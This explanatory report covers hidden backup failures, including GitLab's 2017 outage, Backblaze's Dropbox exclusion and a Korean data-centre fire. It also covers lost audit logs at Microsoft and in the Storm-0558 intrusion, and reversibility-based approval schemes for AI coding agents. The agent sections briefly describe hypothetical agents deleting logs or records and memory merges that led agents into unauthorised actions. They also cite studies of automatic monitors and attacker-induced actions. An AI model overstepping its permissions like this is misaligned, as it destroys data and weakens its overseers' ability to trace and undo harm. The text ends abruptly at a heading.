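A backup that no agent can delete is still useless if the job that makes it broke months ago. A broken backup job is a *hidden failure*, a fault in a protective system that shows only when someone tests the protection or needs it. Users complain within minutes when a database server breaks, but a broken backup job affects nobody until someone needs to restore data.

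### What GitLab found when it needed its backups

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes such failures. That evening, the database was under heavy load, partly from spam and partly from a background job deleting an employee's account after a troll had reported it for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC, the replica had fallen so far behind that the main server had removed log segments the replica still needed. GitLab kept no separate archive of the log, so engineers had to wipe the replica and copy the whole database to it again.

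The copying program seemed to hang. It was in fact waiting for the main server to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made this clear. At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and cleared the data folder again, this time on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, when about 300 gigabytes were already gone. The team then looked for a copy to restore:

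| Copy | Intended use | State on 31 January |
|---|---|---|
| Daily database dump | Restoring after a loss | None in the storage bucket |
| Azure disk snapshots | Replacing a failed disk | Never enabled for the database servers |
| Replica | Taking over if the main server fails | Already wiped for the rebuild |
| Daily snapshot | Refreshing the test system | Usable, almost 24 hours old |
| Snapshot made by hand | A load test | Usable, about six hours old |

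The dumps, full exports of the database, failed because the job used the export program from PostgreSQL 9.2, which stops with an error when the database is newer. The database ran version 9.6. GitLab's installation package chose the program's version by looking at the database's data folder, and used 9.2 if there was none. The job ran on an application server, which had no such folder. The job sent an e-mail after each failure, but the receiving server rejected the messages because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab also deleted old dumps automatically, so any from before the fault were gone too.

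An engineer had made the six-hour-old snapshot at 17:20 for a test unrelated to backups. Without it, GitLab would have had to restore the automatic snapshot from 01:00 and lose more than 22 hours of changes. Even with the 17:20 snapshot, GitLab lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored separately and survived, and GitLab later used it to recreate the lost projects, but without their issues and proposed changes.

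Both usable copies came from the process that supplied the test system. Staff worked with that system, so they would probably have noticed if its data had stopped arriving. Nobody worked with the dumps or ran a *restore test*, which means loading a restore point into a separate environment and checking that the result is complete and usable. GitLab says the tests weren't run because no one was responsible for the backup procedure.

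Having several backup methods may have made matters worse, because GitLab had left disk snapshots off for its database servers, assuming the other methods were sufficient. After the outage, it planned to appoint an owner for data durability, monitor its backups and test restores automatically. When it published its report ten days after the outage, the latest dump was three days old because engineers were still rebuilding the replicas, but this time a public dashboard showed the gap.

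### Jobs that report success

GitLab's alarm worked only if the failing job sent a message and the mail system delivered it. Such an alarm also fails if the job never starts. A safer design is for a separate system to check for a recent backup and raise an alarm if there is none. At GitLab, this would have exposed the fault within about a day of the first failed dump.

Checking that a backup job ran normally doesn't help if it copied the wrong data. Suppose an agent tidying a server moves all customer files to a new disk and leaves the old folder empty. The nightly job copies the empty folder and reports success. If the company keeps 14 nightly copies, the last one containing the files expires two weeks later. A drop in the size of the backup would reveal the problem, but only if the folder made up a large part of it.

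A copy can also open normally but lack one kind of data. GitLab's process for the test system removed webhooks, the settings it uses to notify outside services of changes, so that tests would not send real notifications. When engineers used the test copy to rebuild the live site, they had to recover the webhooks from a second copy. If they had checked only that the database started and contained projects, they could have missed that the webhooks were gone.

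*Tradeoffs in Resiliency* (Bennett, 2018) draws on five years of data integrity work across Google. It reports that services storing very different kinds of data kept running into the same obstacles to recovery. Companies can therefore learn a lot from failures in systems unlike their own, including home computer backups.

### A backup service that narrowed its coverage

Backblaze sells unlimited backup for home computers. One customer discovered by chance that their backup no longer contained a Dropbox folder, and described the problem on a Mac users' forum in *WARNING! Backblaze now ignoring Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive, iCloud Drive, etc*. The older copies were gone too, although the customer paid extra to keep old versions permanently. In a test with a new account on a new Mac, Backblaze copied every folder except Dropbox.

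*Backblaze No Longer Backs Up Dropbox* (Tsai, 2025) collects reports from December 2025 to July 2026 that Backblaze had stopped backing up Dropbox folders. Backblaze had announced the change only in its release notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Backblaze silently redefines 'unlimited' backups*. In the notes, quoted in LowEndBox's *Backblaze's "Betrayal"*, Backblaze said that excluding cloud storage folders prevents performance problems and excessive data use. One reader of Tsai's blog found that the program's list of exclusions did not mention Dropbox.

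Backblaze later defended the decision in *The Changing Landscape of Cloud Sync*. Services such as Dropbox and OneDrive used to store complete files on the computer, but now often leave only placeholders that point to online copies. Backing up a placeholder would save the pointer, not the file, so Backblaze excluded these folders rather than give customers "a false sense of security".

This is a good reason to skip placeholders, since a backup full of them would be another job that succeeds with the wrong contents. But Tsai objects that Backblaze also skips files stored in full on the computer, and notes that a competing program, Arq, can back up both. The lack of notice is harder to defend, because customers who did not know about the exclusion had the same false sense of security that Backblaze wanted to avoid.

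Customers still have their files in Dropbox or OneDrive, but Tom's Hardware points out that most such services keep deleted files for only 30 days. For someone who had a year of history at Backblaze, the undo window for these files may have shrunk to a month, even though they changed no settings.

Customers have also struggled to find out what Backblaze covers now. The company says it has added support for iCloud Drive and Google Drive. In May 2026, users quoted by Tsai found that their iCloud documents and desktop folders were in the backup but their other iCloud folders were not. Support staff told another user that Backblaze did not cover iCloud Drive at all. One reader had an app copy the cloud files into an ordinary folder every hour and recommended this workaround to others, but later discovered that Backblaze was skipping that folder too. Copies that the reader made by hand were backed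 up.

Another complaint, which may be mistaken, came from the developer Robert Reese. He reported that Backblaze had stopped copying the hidden folders where Git keeps a project's history, which would matter to anyone who relies on them to undo an agent's edits. One of Tsai's readers replied that the restore page hides such folders by default, and found their own up to date on a Mac. Reese was using Windows, so both may be right. Restoring one of these folders is a better test than looking for it on the restore page.

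An automatic update can change what a backup covers, so a folder that was restored in a test before the update may no longer be in the backup.

### Data left out of the backup in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, a fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon disrupted 709 information systems. The fire started while workers were dismantling lithium batteries to move them. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that services took 95 days to return fully to normal.

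The worst loss of data was on G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files. It held 858 terabytes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. Jeong (2025), in *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available*, explains that the drive had been in use since 2018 and that officials were required to keep their work files there. Jeong reports that 750,000 civil servants were affected, while The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* gives about 191,000 at 74 agencies.

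State auditors published their findings in September 2026. The data centre had excluded G-Drive and a collection of national fire agency data from its backups because they were large and unstructured (김, 2026, *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*). Both are permanently lost. The operators knew about the exclusion, but an official who had to save files on a government drive could reasonably have assumed it was backed up.

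The Asia Business Daily reported soon after the fire that an external backup had not been possible because the storage was so large and slow. Size alone can't explain the lack of a backup, since Google restored almost twice as much data from tape in 2012. G-Drive had been running for seven years, and a first full copy would have taken about 80 days even at one gigabit per second. Later backups would have needed to copy only the changes.

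Of the 709 systems, 237 had their backups in the same server room as the originals, and the fire destroyed both. Their backup jobs may have run without error until that evening. Only 54 of the 709 had disaster recovery systems, according to 김, and operators used just seven of these in the recovery. An inventory of installed recovery systems would have greatly overstated the capacity to recover.

Backups can also omit data that nobody decided to exclude. If a backup job works from a list of databases, a new database has no backup until someone adds it, and an agent may create several in a day. It is safer to back up everything by default and list the exceptions. An outdated list then wastes storage but doesn't lose data, and someone has to give a reason for each exception, as the managers of G-Drive would have had to do.

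### Copies that nobody can open

*Achieving Resilience* (Wunder, Wash and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data loss on personal devices, includes an account from a participant who copied treasured photos to an external drive because a laptop had become unreliable. The drive then would not open, the laptop stopped working soon afterwards, and the participant lost all the photos.

If the only key to an encrypted backup is on the server that the backup protects, one disk failure destroys both the data and the means of restoring it. One of Tsai's readers, planning for a house fire, thought the main problem would be recovering the credentials for the online copy.

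Keys can also be lost gradually. Suppose a company replaces its encryption key every January and deletes the old one. Every backup made since January still opens, so a restore test on last night's copy succeeds. The company discovers that older backups are unreadable only when it needs one, perhaps because someone has just noticed damage from the autumn. Restore tests should therefore include the oldest backup the company intends to rely on.

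Software upgrades can also cause backups to fail by leaving a program and its data on incompatible versions. At GitLab, the export program was too old for the live database. A company may also find that its current program can't load a backup from five years ago. To prevent this, it can keep a working installation of the old program, or use it to load the old backups and save them in the new format before retiring it. Neither is difficult at the time of the upgrade, but both may be impossible several years later, when the old program no longer runs on any of the company's machines.

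### Restores that take too long

GitLab's usable snapshot was on the test system, which had cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits per second. Copying the data back took around 18 hours, and GitLab.com was down for most of that time. At that speed, 18 hours is enough to copy just under 500 gigabytes. Two years later, GitLab's full copy was about two terabytes, which would have taken about three days to copy from the same disks.

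The time needed to copy data depends on its size and the speed of the slowest part of the route:

| Amount of data | 60 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 gigabytes | 18.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 2 terabytes | 3.1 days | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 858 terabytes (G-Drive) | 3.6 years | 79 days | 8 days |

These figures leave out the time to find the right copy, apply logged changes and check the result. They also show how a restore can become too slow even when nothing has broken. If a company's data doubles every year, a restore that took three hours at the last test takes twelve hours two years later.

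The time needed to restore a copy can depend on its location as well as its size. GitLab reports that Azure disk snapshots usually restored very quickly within the same storage account, which could hold about 30 terabytes. Restoring to a machine in a different account could take days, and in one case took more than a week. A restore test within the same account would not have revealed this delay, but a real disaster might well force staff to use another account.

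A slow restore can still be worthwhile. Few people would mind waiting a week for old family photos. But a supervisor who lets an agent change a shop's order database because "there is a backup" should know whether restoring it would close the shop for 20 minutes or three days.

### How often restores fail

Reliable figures are scarce, and the best of those available here concern private individuals. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 1,423 people in Germany, Britain and the United States, with samples that nearly matched the population in age and gender. Of these, 656 had lost data at some point, and 276 had tried to restore it from a backup in the incident they described:

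| Experience with the backup | People | Share of the 276 |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 131 | 47% |
| Outdated or incomplete | 67 | 24% |
| Complicated to restore | 51 | 18% |
| Restore failed | 44 | 16% |
| Backup no longer accessible | 23 | 8% |
| Did not know how to restore | 16 | 6% |

According to the paper's abstract, over half of these people had outdated or incomplete backups, but the figure in the detailed results is 24%. "Over half" fits the share who had a problem of any kind.

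Restores failed for 16% of the 276 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 12% to 21%. Participants described the loss they remembered best, which adds a bias that is harder to measure, since people probably remember a failed restore better than an easy one. More than half of the incidents were also over three years old. The survey is good evidence that restoring personal data often goes wrong, but it can't provide a failure rate for a company with professional administrators.

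For companies, most figures come from surveys that backup vendors have paid for. Vendors have an interest in alarming results, and the respondents are reporting on their own work, often from memory. The questions also vary so much that the answers do not measure the same thing:

- IDC (2025), in a white paper for the recovery software maker Zerto, found that backup-related errors played a part in about a third of cases where organisations had lost data for good. Only 56 organisations answered this question, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 46%, and IDC itself urges caution. All 56 had already lost data, so the figure does not show how often restores fail.
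- Arcserve's *Benchmark Data Resilience in 2026* reports that 35.4% met their targets for recovery time and data loss in testing. A restore that takes five hours against a target of four misses the target, but it still brings the data back.
- BetaNews' *Two out of three companies lose data due to failed backups* covers a survey by Apricorn, which makes encrypted drives. Among large British companies that had needed their backups, 27% recovered everything, down from 45% in 2022.

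Such figures can be unstable, as the Apricorn results show. The share of respondents who blamed a failed recovery on a lack of robust backup processes rose from 2% in 2022 to 32% in the later survey. British companies' backups are unlikely to have worsened so much so quickly. It is more likely that the respondents or the wording of the question changed.

A larger sample doesn't correct for slanted questions or for respondents who don't know whether their backups work. Compare the Cloud, reporting on a survey for Veeam, acknowledged that the framing suited the vendor but argued that the sample size and the number of countries gave the results reasonable weight. A large sample reduces only random error, so if a survey has either problem, asking 3,000 people instead of 300 produces the same wrong answer with more apparent precision.

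Records of actual restores would be better evidence than what customers say they do. Keepit, another backup vendor, makes this point in the introduction to its 2026 data report, which examines what its customers restore. The records still cover only one company's customers, and they don't reveal broken backups that customers never try to restore.

Keepit also commissioned a survey about AI agents. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 300 IT decision-makers were confident that their disaster recovery plans covered agents, while 32% tested those plans monthly. The figures are compatible, because a plan tested every quarter may work well. But GitLab's staff were also confident enough in their dumps to leave disk snapshots switched off, and they could have found their mistake by trying to restore a single dump.

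## Logs that are gone when someone needs to know what happened

A restore test can confirm that a copy loads, but staff also have to know which copy to load and what to take from it, which they usually learn from logs. The log a database uses to replay changes may not be enough. PostgreSQL's, for example, does not record which user made a change. To find that out, a company needs an *audit log*, a record of who did what and when.

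### Separating bad changes from good ones

Staff can often find out when a table was deleted without a log, by checking the nightly backups for the last one that contains it. Wrong edits are harder to trace. Suppose an agent wrongly marks 300 former customers as active between Monday and Wednesday, while staff correct 900 other records. Comparing Monday's backup with the current table shows 1,200 changed rows, but not which 300 are wrong. The company would lose the 900 corrections if it restored the whole table, and would bill 300 people by mistake if it restored nothing. If an audit log records which account made each change, someone can find the rows the agent changed and restore only those.

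This works only if the agent has its own account. If it uses a staff member's login, the log shows the wrong edits and the corrections under the same name.

The log also has to go back far enough. A company that keeps monthly copies for 89 days and logs for 30 still has a clean copy of data that an agent damaged 40 days ago. But it no longer has a record of when the damage began or which rows the agent changed, so it may restore a copy that looks clean but already contains the first errors.

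### How log entries get lost

Many logs have a maximum size. According to NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management*, a full log may overwrite its old entries or stop recording. Like a rule that keeps a fixed number of backups, a size limit covers less time when more is happening. A one-gigabyte log covers 50 days if a server writes 20 megabytes a day, but only two days if an agent gets stuck in a loop and writes 500 megabytes a day. If the log overwrites old entries, it loses the start of the problem first, and if it stops recording, it misses everything that happens after it fills up.

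Busy services also save money by *sampling*, which means recording only some events. If a service records one request in 100, a single deletion has a 1% chance of appearing in the log. If an agent makes 50 wrong changes, there is about a 40% chance that the log shows any of them, and practically no chance that it shows them all. Sampling is fine for measuring how fast a service responds, but undoing changes requires a record of each one. Some systems record every failed request and sample only the successful ones, but a harmful deletion normally succeeds, so it will probably still be missing from the log.

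The person or program that did the damage may also delete the log. Attackers do this to hide what they did. An agent told to free disk space might do it without meaning any harm, because log files are large and look disposable. White House memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), required US agencies to copy their logs promptly to a central server or to media that nobody can overwrite. It also required them to record the clearing of audit logs and changes to logging policies.

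Some logs use a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters or removes an entry, the codes no longer match, but they can't be used to recover what was lost. However, deleting the newest entries doesn't break the chain, so it goes undetected unless another system holds a copy of the latest code.

### Microsoft's missing weeks

Microsoft lost part of its customers' security logs covering more than two weeks in September 2024. TechRadar's *Microsoft says it has lost 'weeks' worth of security logs* quotes a notice in which the company blamed "a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents". These agents were log-collection programs, not AI agents, and some of them malfunctioned while uploading data between 2 and 19 September. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft reports losing part of its enterprise customers' security logs* gives a longer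 period, from early September to early October, and traces the loss to a faulty update meant to fix another problem in log collection. This is consistent with Microsoft's statement to Cybersecurity Dive that it solved the problem by rolling back a service change.

The loss affected Entra, which manages logins, and the security products Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud. Software that looks for attacks in a log doesn't raise an alarm about entries that never arrive, so a customer may well have assumed that little had happened during those two weeks. The loss was also partial, and people are less likely to notice a drop in the number of entries than a complete stop.

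Microsoft said it had told every affected customer, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not heard from the company. If one of them had searched the log in November to find out who deleted an account on 10 September, it might have found no record of the deletion and concluded that the account had never existed.

Young's memorandum required an alert in near real time whenever logging stopped unexpectedly. Such an alert might not catch a collector that drops only a third of its entries. To catch partial losses, a company can perform a harmless action at set times, such as creating and deleting a test account, and check that both log entries arrive.

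### The stolen key of Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into e-mail accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. It took about 60,000 e-mails from the US State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that let users into their mailboxes. Investigators needed to know when the harm began and what it affected, just as someone planning a restore would, although no backup can undo the theft of an e-mail.

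The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June. The next day, its analysts saw several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of every access to a mailbox, which Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence.

The Commerce Department, another victim, had no such licence. Microsoft switched on the better logging after the attack but could not supply earlier entries, because it had never collected them. Microsoft first reported that the group had entered Commerce's systems and taken data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that the first access was on 6 June. If an intruder altered data, a 15-day error would be enough to make staff choose the wrong restore point. British victims also lacked the better logs, so Britain's cyber security agency could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

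Paying for the log was not enough either. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and the State Department based its detection rules on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. The board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge. Microsoft made some of its logs free in 2023 and extended their default retention that October, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

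Even the start date of the intrusion is uncertain. Microsoft gave it as 15 May, but the board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because the company's standard logs went back only 30 days. The intrusion was discovered on 15 June, so those logs would have begun on about 16 May, almost the same date. Some evidence suggests that the logs did capture the beginning, since the first malicious activity Microsoft found came days after the group had set up its servers for the attack. Still, when the first sign of damage is close to the oldest entry in a log, staff should assume that the damage may be older and look for an earlier restore point.

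The key had been stolen even earlier. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) suggested that a crash in April 2021 had left the key in a crash dump, a saved copy of a failed program's memory, and that the group had later reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs with specific evidence of this because of its retention policies. In November 2023 it told the board that parts of this explanation were inaccurate, and in March 2024 it added a public correction saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key.

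By then Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group got the key. It also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. An organisation can easily replace one key, but it can't be sure that its repair is complete if it doesn't know what else the intruder reached.

### Rules on how long to keep logs

Microsoft would have needed logs going back 26 months to investigate in June 2023 what had happened in April 2021. Young's memorandum, issued after the earlier, large SolarWinds intrusion, required federal agencies to keep most kinds of log for 30 months, the first 12 in active storage and the other 18 in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. Agencies had to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. These rules did not apply to Microsoft's corporate network.

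Agencies had two years to comply, and most failed. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that three of 23 agencies had reached the required level by August 2023. Three more were at the basic level and 17 at the lowest, "not effective". An agency stayed at the lowest level if even one of its components only partly met the most critical requirements, so the rating doesn't mean that an agency had no useful logs. Agencies blamed technical difficulties and a lack of staff. All 19 of GAO's recommendations on logging were still open in May 2026.

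On 22 May 2026, the White House dropped the long retention periods for logs. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the old memorandum on the ground that keeping vast quantities of logs without clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Staff must now be able to search logs immediately for at least six months and retrieve them for at least a year.

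The new memorandum is not quite consistent about searchable logs. Its list of minimum requirements includes six months of them, but the highest level with a deadline requires only three. The next level up requires six months, but agencies have no deadline for reaching it.

An agency that keeps logs for only a year could not investigate a theft from 26 months ago. Still, a year of logs that agencies actually keep is better than the 30 months that most never managed. The new rules also require logs to identify who performed an operation and which items they accessed, modified or destroyed, which matters for undo. *Logging Reference Architecture*, the guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published in August 2026 to go with the rules, warns that an agency may collect a log and still be unable to use it. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* lists the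 reasons: entries may arrive too late, lack key details, carry unreliable times or survive only as summaries.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, which Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, they start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products as a safety component, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

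Few supervisors of coding agents can rely on this law. An agent that maintains a company's database is not normally a high-risk system, so its owner will usually have no duty under the act to log the agent's actions. Where the duty does apply, it is meant to help people identify risks and monitor the system, so a log could satisfy it without containing the old values of the data the system changed.

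### What an agent's transcript leaves out

Coding agents usually save a transcript of each session, with the user's instructions, the commands the agent ran and the results. The transcript is often the only record of why the agent did something, but it may not be kept for long. According to its 2025 documentation, Claude Code by default deleted a transcript the first time the program started more than 30 days after the session's last activity. Under that setting, a user who notices damage after six weeks and opens the agent to ask about it may delete the transcript by doing so. Users can choose a longer period, but copying each transcript to storage that the agent cannot change is safer, since the original is typically on the machine where the agent works.

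Even a complete transcript can lack the information needed to undo an action. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent records through an automatic monitor. The records rarely included approvals and never included times. A supervisor needs the time of a command to know which restore points are older than it, and needs the approvals to tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one. The monitor had the same difficulty with these records and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

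An AI model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session fills the agent's working context, the software around the model shortens it. This is called *compaction*, and it often replaces older parts of the session with a summary. The summary may leave out an instruction the user gave at the start, such as not to touch the table of cancellations.

Such losses seem to be common. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction programs kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints, and agents usually did worse than without compaction. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them in the context preserved most of them. In another experiment, agents solved as many software tasks when old command results were replaced with placeholders as when they were summarised, and using placeholders cost less. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that constraints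 are lost through rewriting, not shortening. This is plausible, but the second experiment did not measure how many constraints were kept.

Compaction also makes it harder to work out what went wrong. It can remove the instruction about the table from the agent's context an hour before the deletion. If it does, the full transcript still shows the instruction followed by the deletion, so a reader concludes that the agent disobeyed. Disobedience and a lost instruction need different remedies, and investigators can tell them apart only if a copy of the context was saved after each compaction. Large command outputs fill the context faster, so an agent that reads a lot of data may lose its instructions sooner.

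### Decisions with no link to their source

Many agents also have a memory that lasts from one session to the next. An agent might note in March that "the old customer folder is no longer needed" and delete the folder in June because of that note. To judge whether other actions need reversing too, a supervisor has to know where the note came from, such as an instruction from the owner, a guess by the agent or a sentence on a web page.

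When agents merge and tidy their notes, they often lose the limits that a source placed on its claims. Shah and Kathrotia report tests in which merged notes kept a claim but dropped its limits in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. This led to unauthorised actions, which stopped when the system labelled each note with the authority behind it.

Researchers have paid less attention to such records than to memory itself. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up. It warns that merging notes can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while the summary still does well on recall tests. Developers who test only recall could therefore miss the loss. The survey covers publications, so it is weaker evidence about what commercial products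 record.

CISA's guidance covers a similar gap in security work, where analysts increasingly use AI to sort alerts. CISA treats an AI system's output as derived data and tells agencies to "preserve the relationship between the original record and the derived output". The same rule would suit an agent's memory. Each note would cite the message or file it came from, and each action would cite the notes it was based on.

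Shah and Kathrotia built software that keeps such references. It makes an entry whenever information moves between the agent's context, its memory and the outside world, and stores the entries where the agent cannot alter them. They tested it on 240 runs, half of which contained a fault that they had planted:

| What the log contained | Share of faulty runs in which it led to the exact step at fault |
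|---|---|
| Standard events in an agent's run | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| All transfers, without references to sources | 48.3% |
| All transfers, with references | 98.3% |

The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the log to record the same kinds of fault. But the drop from 98.3% to 48.3% does show the effect of the references, since the two logs differed only in those. The entries also take up little space, about half a megabyte per thousand. Agents that work through screenshots need far more, because nobody can fetch an old screen again, so it has to be saved.

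A note's reference to its source is useless once the source is deleted, so Shah and Kathrotia require the part of a session that produced a note to be kept for as long as the note. An agent that deletes its transcripts after 30 days but keeps its memory indefinitely breaks this rule. In June, it would still have a note written in March, but the conversation that explains the note would have been deleted in April.

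## Undo features for AI agents and what they do not restore

Many coding agents have an undo feature that is separate from the backups of the systems they work on. This feature makes people more willing to let an agent act without asking. Whether they should be depends on which changes the feature can undo, and for how long.

### Approval rules based on reversibility

Under the usual rule, an agent may take reversible actions freely and must ask before irreversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each:

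| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act freely |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
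| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act without a person's approval |

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The software that runs the agent can use these marks to decide when to ask for approval. But the marks do not specify how to reverse an action, what that would take or how long it remains possible.

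Claude Code asks before each action by default, but users can turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action, which adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters. Someone who intervenes after a harmful action also needs a working undo.

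In the same study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 calls that agents had made to tools, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. If calls were independent, an agent that made 100 of them at this rate would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster, so fewer tasks include one, but those that do may include several.

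The 0.8% is a rough estimate because Claude judged each call from its context, which would rarely show whether a deleted table had a backup or when that backup would expire. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from tests.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools and classed 115 of them, or 21.5%, as irreversible. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because agents can have many irreversible tools but seldom use them. The labels are uncertain, though. One author reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, and only 75 of the new ratings matched the original labels, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

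The rule may also prevent fewer interruptions than its supporters hope. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of agents doing simulated tasks such as customer service. In 1,209 harmless runs, the policy would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for asking before every change. The policy caught all 29 actions that an attacker had induced, compared with 18 for asking before every change, but only because it also treated reading web pages as a possible way to leak data. Saving files before changing them removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests, because few actions in these tasks were file edits that a saved copy could reverse.

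### The reversibility ratio and a graded score

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, in their use of the term, change nothing. *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, *compensable* ones can be offset at a cost, and *irreversible* ones cannot be offset, or only at a prohibitive cost. The *reversibility ratio* of a task is the share of the agent's available tools in the first two classes:

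ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

Suppose an agent that closes old customer accounts has eight tools. Three only read data. Two more, which add a note and mark an account as closed, have exact inverses. The sixth deletes a customer record, which staff can restore from a snapshot. The seventh sends an e-mail, which a correction can partly offset, and the eighth makes a payment that nobody can recall. Six of the eight tools either change nothing or can be undone, so the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75.

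Zhai and colleagues conclude that in a run of n steps, the expected number of compensable or irreversible steps is at least (1 − ρ)n, which is at least ten of the 40 steps in this example. This holds only if the agent uses its compensable and irreversible tools at least as often as its average tool. An agent that reads 38 records and sends two e-mails takes only two such steps. The ratio describes which tools an agent has, so it is a poor forecast of which ones the agent will use. It also gives a tool that deletes one note the same weight as a tool that deletes the whole database.

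Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, calculate a score from 0 to 1 for each proposed action. Their software searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action, using a list, written by hand, of which tools can undo which others. Each entry has a weight w for the curator's confidence in it. A step that leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores

w × (1 − loss)

and a step with an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the software refuses the action if this is below 0.80. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, for example, a step scores 0.855 and passes. With a loss of 0.2 it scores 0.76 and fails.

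A recovery's score is that of its weakest step, so adding steps doesn't lower it unless a new step scores below the rest. A recovery with ten steps that each score 0.81 therefore passes. If those scores were independent probabilities of success, the full recovery would work only about 12% of the time. Kang and colleagues do not present the scores as probabilities, but a supervisor could easily read them that way.

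The method had mixed results with six AI models in simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, but GPT-OSS-120B's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The software had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to return delivered goods, although customers may well have asked for these returns.

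A further test casts doubt on whether the airline gains came from analysing which actions were reversible. The researchers allowed only exact inverses, which none of the airline tools have, so the software refused almost every change. One model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. The scores also measure tasks completed rather than harm prevented.

### Labels that become wrong during a task

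Suppose the agent closing customer accounts starts at 16:00 on Monday and works until Thursday. Its supervisor treats record deletions as reversible because there is a snapshot from noon on Monday, but it expires after 48 hours. At noon on Wednesday, every record the agent has deleted so far is permanently lost. The ratio falls from 6/8 to 5/8, but the agent still has permission to delete records without asking.

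Zhai and colleagues class deleting unique data as irreversible if no backup exists. But they fix the ratio before the task begins, and they don't update the class when a backup expires.

Kang and colleagues' software comes closer, because it rebuilds its picture of the current state at every turn and can make a reversal depend on a condition. If a curator made the reversal depend on the snapshot's existence, the software would block further deletions from noon on Wednesday. It would not warn anyone on Tuesday that time was running out to undo Monday's deletions. It also never carries out the reversal, so it cannot detect a snapshot that exists but won't load.

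Waghmare and Sufi address expiry most directly by requiring a declared lifetime for each saved copy, but their tests did not cover expiry. If saving the copy fails, the action falls back to its stricter class.

*CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same system, keeps the saved copy until the agent's session commits its work, rather than for a fixed time. Each tool has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, a second that makes the change, and a third that can restore the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for instance, the tool exports its structure and contents. When the session commits, the software clears the copy and the change is then final. This prevents the copy from expiring in the middle of a task, but a supervisor who starts reviewing the work only after the commit has no copy to restore.

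### What a checkpoint saves

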